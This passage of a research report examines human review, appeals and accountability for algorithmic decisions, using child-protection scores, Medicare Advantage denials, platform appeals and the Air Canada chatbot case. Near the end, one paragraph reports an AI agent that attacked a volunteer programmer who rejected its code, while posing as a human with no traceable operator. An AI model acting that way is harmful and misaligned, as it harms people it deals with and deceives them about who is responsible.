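They could do this without detecting the fault because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. A low score for a family with a long history would therefore have looked strange. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) likewise attributes the result to their access to the correct information and their freedom to use it. Joan's recruiter would have been in a similar position with the original CV open beside the score.

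The result has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so staff rarely faced an extreme error. A recalculated score is also only a better estimate of the risk, so it can't prove that an override was right for the child. Staff corrected individual cases, but the fault remained in the tool for some time.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a newer study of child protection, reports a randomised trial that measured what happened to 4,681 children in an American county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could consult a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Workers looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

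Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score. The teams seem to have got better at choosing which families to investigate, since they investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, workers no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed since.

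The county would have missed all of this if it had judged its workers by how often they followed the score. A child with a high score may already have a caseworker, so another investigation would add little. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but this comparison depends on modelling because the algorithm alone did not make decisions for any group of families. The trial shows that people can use a fallible output well, but it did not measure how often workers recognised a wrong score.

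The evidence on judges is less encouraging, since overriding an algorithm can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies that found frequent overrides. One study of 62 judges found that a minority outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out relevant information. In other research, departures from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

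### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

Courts also have to review cases that nobody contests. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask to win by default judgment. Worledge and colleagues report that people respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles. Court attorneys check the rest, spending about four minutes on each to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

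Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys debts. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, the judgment should have been for less money, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct before getting a judgment. The court's reviewers were checking a creditor's paperwork, not AI output, so the audit shows that people under time pressure miss errors even without automation.

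The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model looks for relevant quotations and tables, and the program discards any that it cannot find in the court file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the remaining passages, which the user can open on the original page.

In a test of the assistant, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They used the assistant for half of the reviews. With it, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time.

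Average accuracy can hide a large change in how many errors reviewers catch. One requirement is that the creditor must not ask for more than it originally claimed. Accuracy on this point was 90% without the assistant and 91% with it, but students without the assistant caught 11 of the 18 violations, and students with it caught 17. The accuracy figures are similar because students with the assistant also raised about five more false alarms. Catching more violations is a large improvement for people who would otherwise have to pay too much.

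Elsewhere, the gains came mostly from fewer false alarms. The number of defects caught that should have prevented any judgment rose only from eight to nine out of 11. Both groups missed three of the six cases in which the company had failed to prove that it owned the debt. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on points that students working alone got right.

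The design may slightly exaggerate the benefit. After ten minutes, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so slower students could miss defects by running out of time. The test also lasted only one session, and habits can change after a trial ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

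### Which conditions improve review

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices in adequate time. There is reasonable evidence that time matters. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research showing that people rely more on algorithms when they must decide quickly. The Los Angeles study is also suggestive. In a random sample of requests, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court rejected none. Law students working without AI rejected most such requests. The students had more than twice as long as the court's attorneys, but they also had a checklist, and the study did not test the effects of time and the checklist separately.

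The effort needed to correct an error can matter as much as the time reviewers have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. A retailer that asks recruiters to fill in a form for every override, but not for every acceptance, encourages them to accept the AI's suggestions.

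Independent information is the factor best supported by evidence from real workplaces. The staff in Allegheny County and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial all knew things about a family that the score left out. Neither study varied access to this information, so the conclusion that it made the difference is an inference. Reviewers who have such information may also use it poorly. *Discretion in the Loop* cites work showing that people tend to blend their own judgement with the algorithm's, and so rely on the algorithm too much in cases where they know better.

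One way to prevent this blending is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people an AI system's advice with combining human and AI judgements made independently, and finds the independent combination more accurate. At the retailer, the recruiter could mark each application "interview" or "reject" with the score hidden, and a colleague could look at the cases where she and the software disagreed. Joan would benefit only if the recruiter had read the original CV. The recruiter would also have to read all 400 applications, which is the work the retailer bought the software to avoid. The retailer could instead use blind readings for a random sample of the red list, to learn at least how often the software goes wrong.

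Reviewers also need authority, but they may not use it. Staff in Allegheny County did, even though they had to ask a supervisor. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were completely free to choose, but put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness. Making reviewers answer for their decisions may help, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But it could also make reviewers more cautious about overriding if their employer asks them to justify only their overrides.

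Finally, the retailer could insert cases it knows to be wrong and count how many its recruiters catch. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. None of the studies described here tested whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful, but it lets an organisation estimate the share of errors they catch, which it cannot do from an acceptance rate. If a recruiter caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. The retailer would therefore need several rounds of tests to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. It would also need to plant correct outputs that look suspicious, or recruiters could score perfectly by overriding everything. The main weakness of such tests is that they contain only errors somebody has thought of, and nobody at the retailer knew the software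 could lose a page until Joan complained.

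## Who appeals, and what appeals correct

A complaints process corrects only the decisions that somebody complains about. Joan has a good reason to complain because she knows that she has the certificate, but most people who receive an unfavourable decision never challenge it. Appeal figures therefore don't measure how often the original decisions were wrong, although organisations and their critics quote them as if they did.

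### What an overturn rate leaves out

Suppose a health insurer denies 100,000 requests for treatment. Patients appeal 10% of the denials and the insurer overturns 80% of those, so appeals correct 8,000 denials. These figures do not show how often the insurer wrongly denies treatment, because nobody has reviewed the 90,000 denials that patients did not appeal. They therefore do not establish that 80% of all denials were wrong, or that the 92% left standing were right.

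If we assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of the insurer's denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if it was right about everyone who didn't appeal, to 98%, if it was wrong about all of them. The appeal statistics would be the same in either case.

| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of wrong denials corrected |
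|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 100% |
| 5% | 12,500 | 64% |
| 40% | 44,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 80,000 | 10% |
| 100% | 98,000 | 8% |

In general, if a is the share of denials appealed, r the overturn rate and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, then

share of wrong denials corrected = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × u)

The insurer knows a and r but not u, which is probably lower than the overturn rate because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But u could be high in some groups, for example if the sickest patients have the strongest claims and the least energy to appeal.

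The most direct way to find u is to re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials. If reviewers checked 400 of them and found 160 wrong, the estimate would be 40%, give or take 5 percentage points. The insurer would then know that appeals corrected between 17% and 20% of its errors, instead of anywhere between 8% and 100%. The 400 reviews would add little work for an insurer that already handles 10,000 appeals. The sample should also include some denials that the insurer upheld on appeal, since appeal reviewers may have made mistakes too.

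The insurer could also make appealing easier for a random group. Say it sends 1,000 people a completed appeal form with their denial. Without the form, 100 of them would have appealed and 80 would have won. With it, 300 appeal and 200 win. The extra 200 appeals produce 120 reversals, so 60% of the people who appealed only because they got the form had a winning case. This shows how many good cases were lost because people had to fill in a form themselves, but not how many of the 700 who still didn't appeal would have won.

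### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best public figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run health plans for people covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of all denials, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. On the same assumptions as before, the share of wrong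 denials could be from 9% to 98%.

Not all of these denials involve AI. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the federal figures don't show which decisions it influenced, so nobody can use them to calculate an overturn rate for AI-assisted denials. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI.

The figures for 2025 are less useful. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. This does not show that the overturn rate fell from 81%, because the newer figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers also only had to publish percentages, not counts. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of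 denials may have rejected every appeal or received none. Without the number of appeals, readers cannot calculate what share of all denials insurers reversed. A proposed federal rule would require insurers to publish the counts.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reviewed a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts examined the files, and doctors read the medical records in some cases. The office estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria of their own. Others had asked for more documents when the patient's file already contained enough evidence, which is close to what happened to Joan.

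This narrows the range considerably. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and insurers overturned more than eight in ten of the denials appealed, or a little over 6% of all denials. If 13% of denials were wrong, appeals corrected at most about half of the errors. Between 8% and 14% of the unappealed denials would then have been wrong, depending on how many reversals corrected a real error. The calculation is rough, because the two sets of figures cover different insurers and periods, and 250 cases leave a margin of error of several points. But it shows that applying the 80% overturn rate to unappealed denials would be very misleading.

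A decision reversed on appeal was not necessarily an error. A doctor may send a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the insurer was right to deny the original request on the evidence it had, even though the patient needed the treatment.

### Nursing care after hospital

Appeal rates and overturn rates differ a lot between treatments. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests in June 2024 to move patients into skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares those results with the Office's figures for two more expensive kinds of care. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

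| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals reversed a similar share of insurers' denials in all three groups, although appeals succeeded far more often for nursing facilities. Most denials in each group went unchallenged, so the data can't show which group contained the most errors.

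KFF offers another explanation for the 95%. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there would lower the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse its denial in nearly all of them. Its overturn rate would then reflect a wish to avoid outside review as well as the quality of its initial decisions.

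An insurer can lose almost every appeal and still profit from frequent denials. Appeals reverse about 17 of every 100 denied nursing stays. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, so at that price the other 83 denials would save the insurer around $1.3 million, minus whatever it spends on other care for those patients. The watchdog's figures don't show that any insurer denies valid requests on purpose.

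### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processed half of the nursing requests that the HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed. It denied 14% of them, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal, the office found. NaviHealth also developed nH Predict, an AI tool at the centre of a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth by the families of two deceased patients. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the families allege that the company used the tool to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements. UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps to plan care and does not decide coverage.

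The original complaint alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of over 90%, but that figure was the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The same complaint said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those numbers, anywhere from about 0.2% of the denials to almost all of them could have been wrong. The watchdog's 97% figure does not establish the tool's error rate either, because it covers all of naviHealth's nursing denials and does not attribute them to the tool.

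UnitedHealth's internal documents could answer the question better than appeal figures. A judge allowed part of the case to go ahead in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the families' request in six of seven categories (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The claim rests on a promise in the plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The families can therefore win without proving that the tool was inaccurate, if they prove that it made the decisions.

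No court has yet ruled on whether it did. In May 2026 the court moved the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking it to treat the case as a class action. In August the families opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026).

### Complaints against platforms

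According to European Commission figures, users challenged about 165 million decisions with the platforms in roughly the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms reversed around 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the act's independent dispute bodies reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and decided against the platform in 52% of the cases they closed.

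More than 100 million complaints to platforms therefore failed, and only a tiny fraction of them can have reached an independent body. The people who persisted that far are even less typical than those who complained to a platform, so the 52% can't be applied to everyone else. A decision for the user also doesn't always mean somebody found an error. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, has ruled for users by default when a platform didn't send it the disputed content.

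So many complaints create a demand for automated review. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a language model that helps decide appeals from sellers on a large e-commerce platform. (Li and Huang work for Amazon.) One employee reviews a seller's appeal, and a more senior colleague re-examines it if the first rejects it. The senior reviewers often reach a different result because they make extra checks, such as asking a supplier whether an invoice is real, not because they reason better about the same documents.

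The system therefore records which checks reviewers made in past cases. For a new appeal, it finds similar cases, works out which checks would settle the dispute, and looks in the file for the evidence those checks need. If something essential is missing, it asks for more information instead of guessing. This is a sensible design, and it would help Joan if the system asked for proof of her certificate before the retailer rejected her complaint.

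Du and colleagues report that the system agreed with the senior reviewers in 95.8% of test cases, compared with 70.8% for a language model on its own. But there were only 27 test cases, and 95.8% doesn't correspond to a whole number of them. It matches 23 out of 24, while some of the competing methods have scores that fit 27. If the system failed on the other three cases, its score would be 85%. Most of the improvement came from letting the model ask for more information, which raised agreement to 87.5%, and the rest amounts to two cases if the total is 24.

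The platform began using the system on live appeals in January 2026. Its recommendations matched the human reviewer's decisions in 132 of the first 136 cases, or 97.1%, although the paper's abstract gives 96.3%. The system never recommended reinstating a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked. That protects customers and the platform, but wrongly blocked sellers are more worried about being kept blocked. Matching the reviewer's decision also doesn't prove that the decision was right.

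In the live cases, all 136 sellers had already had an appeal rejected by the first reviewer, and the senior reviewers then reinstated 48 of them, or 35%. If other organisations' first reviewers are no better, it is unsafe to assume that a decision upheld on appeal was correct.

### Who does not appeal

Some people don't know they can appeal, or don't know there is anything to appeal against. Joan's letter doesn't mention the software, and even if she has a legal right to contest the decision, she can't use that right until she hears of it. In the survey of social media users discussed earlier, some who didn't appeal said they didn't know how.

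Others do not appeal because the effort seems greater than the likely benefit. Suppose a complaint would take Joan two evenings, which she values at £60, and an interview is worth £200 to her. Complaining makes sense only if she thinks it has at least a 30% chance of success. If she believes companies ignore complaints and puts her chances at 10%, she will drop a case she would probably have won. Publishing a high overturn rate could correct her estimate, although it might also encourage people with hopeless cases to appeal.

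Delay can make a successful appeal worthless. According to the watchdog's figures, an initial denial delayed a patient's care after hospital by five to six days on average, and many patients must pay a daily hospital charge while they wait. A family may reasonably pay for nursing themselves or take the patient home instead of waiting. On the e-commerce platform, one seller of an expired food product won after 107 days and three rounds of appeal. The seller had supplied purchase orders, stock records and a warehouse inspection, and the faulty item was one of more than 4,500 sales. A large business can manage such an appeal, but a seller whose only income comes from the blocked account may have gone out of business by the time it succeeds.

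Fear matters most when a person depends on the organisation. Joan might want to apply to the retailer again and worry that a complaint would count against her. A tenant who challenges a housing office's decision will need the same office when the heating breaks. These fears may be unjustified, but a person can't find out without appealing.

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how people who face several of these obstacles at once follow up and contest decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. In both places, people faced serious barriers to using their rights, and intermediaries such as charity workers and lawyers helped them overcome these barriers. Karusala and colleagues compare the intermediaries' work to "accompaniment" in global health, in which a helper stays with a patient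 for as long as treatment takes. They want organisations to carry more of the burden by preventing wrong denials and making them easier to contest.

The study is qualitative, so it can't show how common each barrier is, and it is more about public services in general than AI. But it gives good reason not to treat an appeal form as sufficient. People who need an intermediary to claim a benefit will probably need one to challenge an automated refusal, and a clearer explanation of the refusal will not replace the intermediary.

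Unequal barriers to appeal can also make a system unfair even if its software makes the same number of mistakes in each group. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people who have a lawyer or an educated relative to help them, and 1,000 people who don't. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed, the office corrects 240 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. That leaves 760 wrong refusals among people with help and 960 among people without.

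An organisation can remove some of this inequality by reviewing decisions that nobody has challenged. Medicare Advantage does this at the second stage, automatically sending a case to independent review when the patient's first appeal fails. Reviewing every denial would be expensive. Reviewing only denials for the groups with the lowest appeal rates would cost less and might find more errors per case.

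### What people value in an appeal

Applicants might want appeals because appeals correct mistakes, or because they want an employer to listen to their case. In the first case, but not necessarily the second, they should want appeals more when the software makes more mistakes.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair should evaluate them. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, the option of a human evaluation from the start, or an independent bias audit. They varied each feature separately so they could measure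 how much it changed the probability that people chose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the probability of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
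| Human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People did not value an appeal more when the error rate was higher. Its value changed by 0.1 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.2). Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change of less than 5 points as negligible, so this is evidence that the effect is small and not just a failure to find one. The opt-out and the audit also met this criterion for a negligible change, but human involvement did not. If anything, people valued human involvement slightly less at the highest error rate, although that result depended on the statistical model.

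A simple calculation shows how surprising the result is. Suppose applicants expected an appeal to correct half of all wrongful rejections, which would help 5 in 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 in 100 at the highest. In the experiment, cutting the error rate by one percentage point raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points. Offering an appeal should therefore have raised that chance by about 7 points at the lowest error rate and 21 at the highest, a difference of 14. Even if applicants expected an appeal to correct only a tenth of the errors, the difference should have been nearly 3 points.

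The appeal was also worth 15 points when the error rate was only 10%. By the same arithmetic, eliminating every wrongful rejection would be worth about as much. Few applicants can have expected an appeal to correct every error, so they probably valued something else about it as well.

The experiment doesn't show what that was. Wang and colleagues suggest that an appeal may signal respect, but also that people may doubt whether appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than stated. People may also find it hard to consider two features of an unfamiliar system together. Participants slightly preferred a human who saw the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. Consistent with this last explanation, that preference did not grow with the error rate either, although only the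 first arrangement lets a human rescue someone like Joan.

The choices were hypothetical and every feature was free, whereas real appeals take time and often fail. Participants also couldn't reject both systems, and they came from an online panel that doesn't represent all job seekers.

Earlier studies had more mixed results. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. According to Wang and colleagues, the type and speed of the review mattered more to participants than who carried it out. When participants explained which process was fairest, they mentioned dignity and being properly understood, but also the likelihood of a favourable outcome. So people care about results when asked directly, although Wang's participants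 did not adjust their choices to the error rate.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) gave 267 people a scenario about a loan application. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations improved people's view of the information they received. Human oversight had no detectable effect. This may not conflict with the large effect of human involvement on job seekers, because supervising a system is different from making the decision. Wang and colleagues also point out that choosing between two systems is a different task from rating one.

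The least encouraging result comes from *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020), which tested several kinds of appeal against automated content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people feel more in control or see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the rules. An appeal about one post can't settle the last three objections. Timing may also help explain why the result differs from that of the hiring experiment, since it is easier to like the idea of an appeal before receiving a bad decision than after.

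### Acceptance without correction

If applicants like appeals regardless of how many mistakes they correct, an organisation could offer a useless one and still benefit. The retailer might advertise a "full review of every complaint" and then run each file through the same software, which would give Joan 54 again. If applicants chose as Wang's participants did, the retailer would still look better to them than a competitor that had halved its error rate but offered no appeal. In the experiment, cutting wrongful rejections from 20% to 10% had an effect of about 14 points, slightly less than adding an appeal.

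Older psychological research makes this a reasonable worry. Wang and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Folger in which being able to express a view reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve the outcome. In later work by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even when the permitted adjustment is too small to improve the results much.

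Being heard can be a benefit in itself, and a court that listens carefully to a losing argument has not cheated anyone. The retailer's review would be different because Joan would rely on it to find an error it could not find. She might also decide not to go to a regulator, believing somebody had already checked.

In Vaccaro's experiment, appeals did not increase acceptance, which is some evidence that people aren't so easily satisfied. Abiri warns that people learn to see a hollow process as a performance, which also suggests that the benefit would fade. But applicants deal with most employers only once or twice, and an unsuccessful applicant rarely learns whether her appeal failed because she was wrong or because nobody looked, so a bad reputation could take a long time to develop.

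None of these studies compared an effective appeal with a useless one in an AI system. Researchers could easily test this directly in the hiring experiment by telling participants what share of wrongful rejections each appeal corrects, say 5% or 60%. If people valued both about equally, organisations would have little reason to pay for the better one. If they strongly preferred the 60% appeal, publishing correction rates would give employers a reason to improve them, provided an outsider had checked the rates by re-examining rejected appeals as well as successful ones.

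## Who must answer for an output, and how systems get corrected

Giving Joan an interview leaves the fault in the software. Whether anyone fixes it depends on who has to answer for it, to whom, and what happens if they give a bad answer.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

Much of the research on AI accountability takes its definition of the term from public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), calls the body that questions an actor about its conduct a "forum". The consequences for the actor can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman usually can't punish an agency, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's report can put pressure on the minister.

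At Joan's retailer, the relationships might look like this.

| Actor | What they must explain | Forum | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Why the software skips pages | The retailer, a regulator | Losing the contract, an order to fix the fault |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Why it rejected Joan on an unchecked score | A regulator, a court | A new decision, compensation, a fine |
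| Hiring manager | Why recruiters had no time to open the red files | The retailer's directors | Losing control of the recruitment process |
| Reviewer (the recruiter) | Why she didn't open Joan's file | The hiring manager | Retraining, discipline |

Joan isn't a forum in any row, and researchers disagree about whether she should be. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats regulators as the forum and adds the public as a third party, often with courts to settle disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that being harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always makes someone a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. On the second view, the retailer owes Joan an answer even if no regulator takes an interest.

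When many people contributed to a mistake, an outsider can rarely tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the whole organisation accountable, or the person at the top, or any member for everything the organisation did, or each individual for their own part. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate. For Joan the first is the most practical, because she can complain to the retailer without finding out who chose the software. But fining the retailer doesn't by itself fix the fault. Somebody inside still has to work out which employee or supplier can fix it, and make them do it.

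### How responsibility gets lost in the supply chain

The provider may not have written the part of the software that lost Joan's page. It could be renting a text-extraction service from a second company, which runs the service on a third company's servers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for how far along the supply chain each company can see. The retailer knows its provider and perhaps the provider's supplier, but no company beyond that. The extraction company may not know that employers use its service to reject people. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no company knows enough about both the technology and its use to assess the risks reliably.

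*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company at the end of the chain may not hear of a risk. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created one, or the risk may arise only when their products work together. The missing page could be an example of the third. The extraction service might correctly report that it had processed page one and was still working on page two, while the scoring software treated this first message as the complete CV.

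Contracts make this worse. Cobbe and colleagues describe large providers that offer customers take-it-or-leave-it terms, disclaim liability for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw those services. European data protection law tends to treat the customer as in charge and the provider as acting on its instructions, even when the customer is a small firm that can neither access nor influence the model.

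*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the deployer responsible but also allocate responsibility to others according to their contribution, knowledge and control. That seems sensible as long as Joan can get her correction from the retailer without waiting for the companies to settle who pays. Similarly, a shop refunds a customer for a faulty kettle and then pursues the manufacturer, and the customer doesn't have to prove which factory made the thermostat. A manufacturer can trace a bad batch of thermostats and recall it, but Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that would make a failure easy to isolate and correct.

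A big customer can demand better terms. Lawfare reports recommendations that US government contracts require contestability as a core feature and stop contractors from using trade secrecy to obstruct challenges. A retailer filling one warehouse vacancy has much less bargaining power, but an industry association could negotiate standard terms for its members.

### Blaming the nearest human

If the retailer can't trace a failure past its provider, it may blame its recruiter. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame a failure of a complex automated system on a human who had little control over it. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

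Examples in The Observer's account of her work include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet, and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber. The Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that its software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and that Uber had set the car's own emergency braking to turn off when the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

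The driver bore some blame, since police said a television programme had been streaming on her phone. Elish's argument holds even when operators are partly at fault, as long as the blame they receive is out of proportion to their control and ends the search for other causes. At the retailer, the manager could discipline the recruiter for not opening Joan's file and consider the matter closed. But the recruiter had 400 applications and no warning that the software lost pages. If tests with planted errors showed that most of her colleagues also missed such cases, the retailer would have good evidence that the fault lay in how it had designed the job.

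### The Air Canada chatbot

A Canadian case shows that a deployer can struggle to shift blame to its software. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay but offered him a C$200 voucher.

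Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

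Moffatt won without knowing how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about it. (It was probably not a modern language model, because the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released.) He had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him and a written policy that contradicted it, which is better evidence than most people rejected by scoring software have.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than a decision about a person. It also required the airline to compensate only one customer, and didn't require it to repair the chatbot or look for other customers it had misled. If 500 people had received the same answer and only one had sued, paying him would have cost the airline much less than refunding them all.

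Air Canada's responsibility was at least easy to establish, because its name was on the website. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements nobody can be held accountable, however hard people try, because none of the participants can fill the actor's role. They developed 20 diagnostic questions from a literature review and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and tried them on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent used a human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 warning signs covered by their questions.

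Nguyen and colleagues accept, however, that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. If a hosting company checked who was running each agent, there would be someone to hold accountable. The organisations in this report use AI under their own names, so there is nearly always someone to hold accountable.

### Three systems that ran for years

Three governments let faulty systems run for years, although a government is even easier to identify as responsible than an airline. Two of the three systems used fixed rules and no machine learning, though all three cases are often described as AI scandals.

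Australia's Robodebt scheme, a welfare debt system, relied on simple arithmetic. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, which the scheme divided evenly across the fortnights. For example, a woman might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and receive benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but it produces a debt she does not owe.

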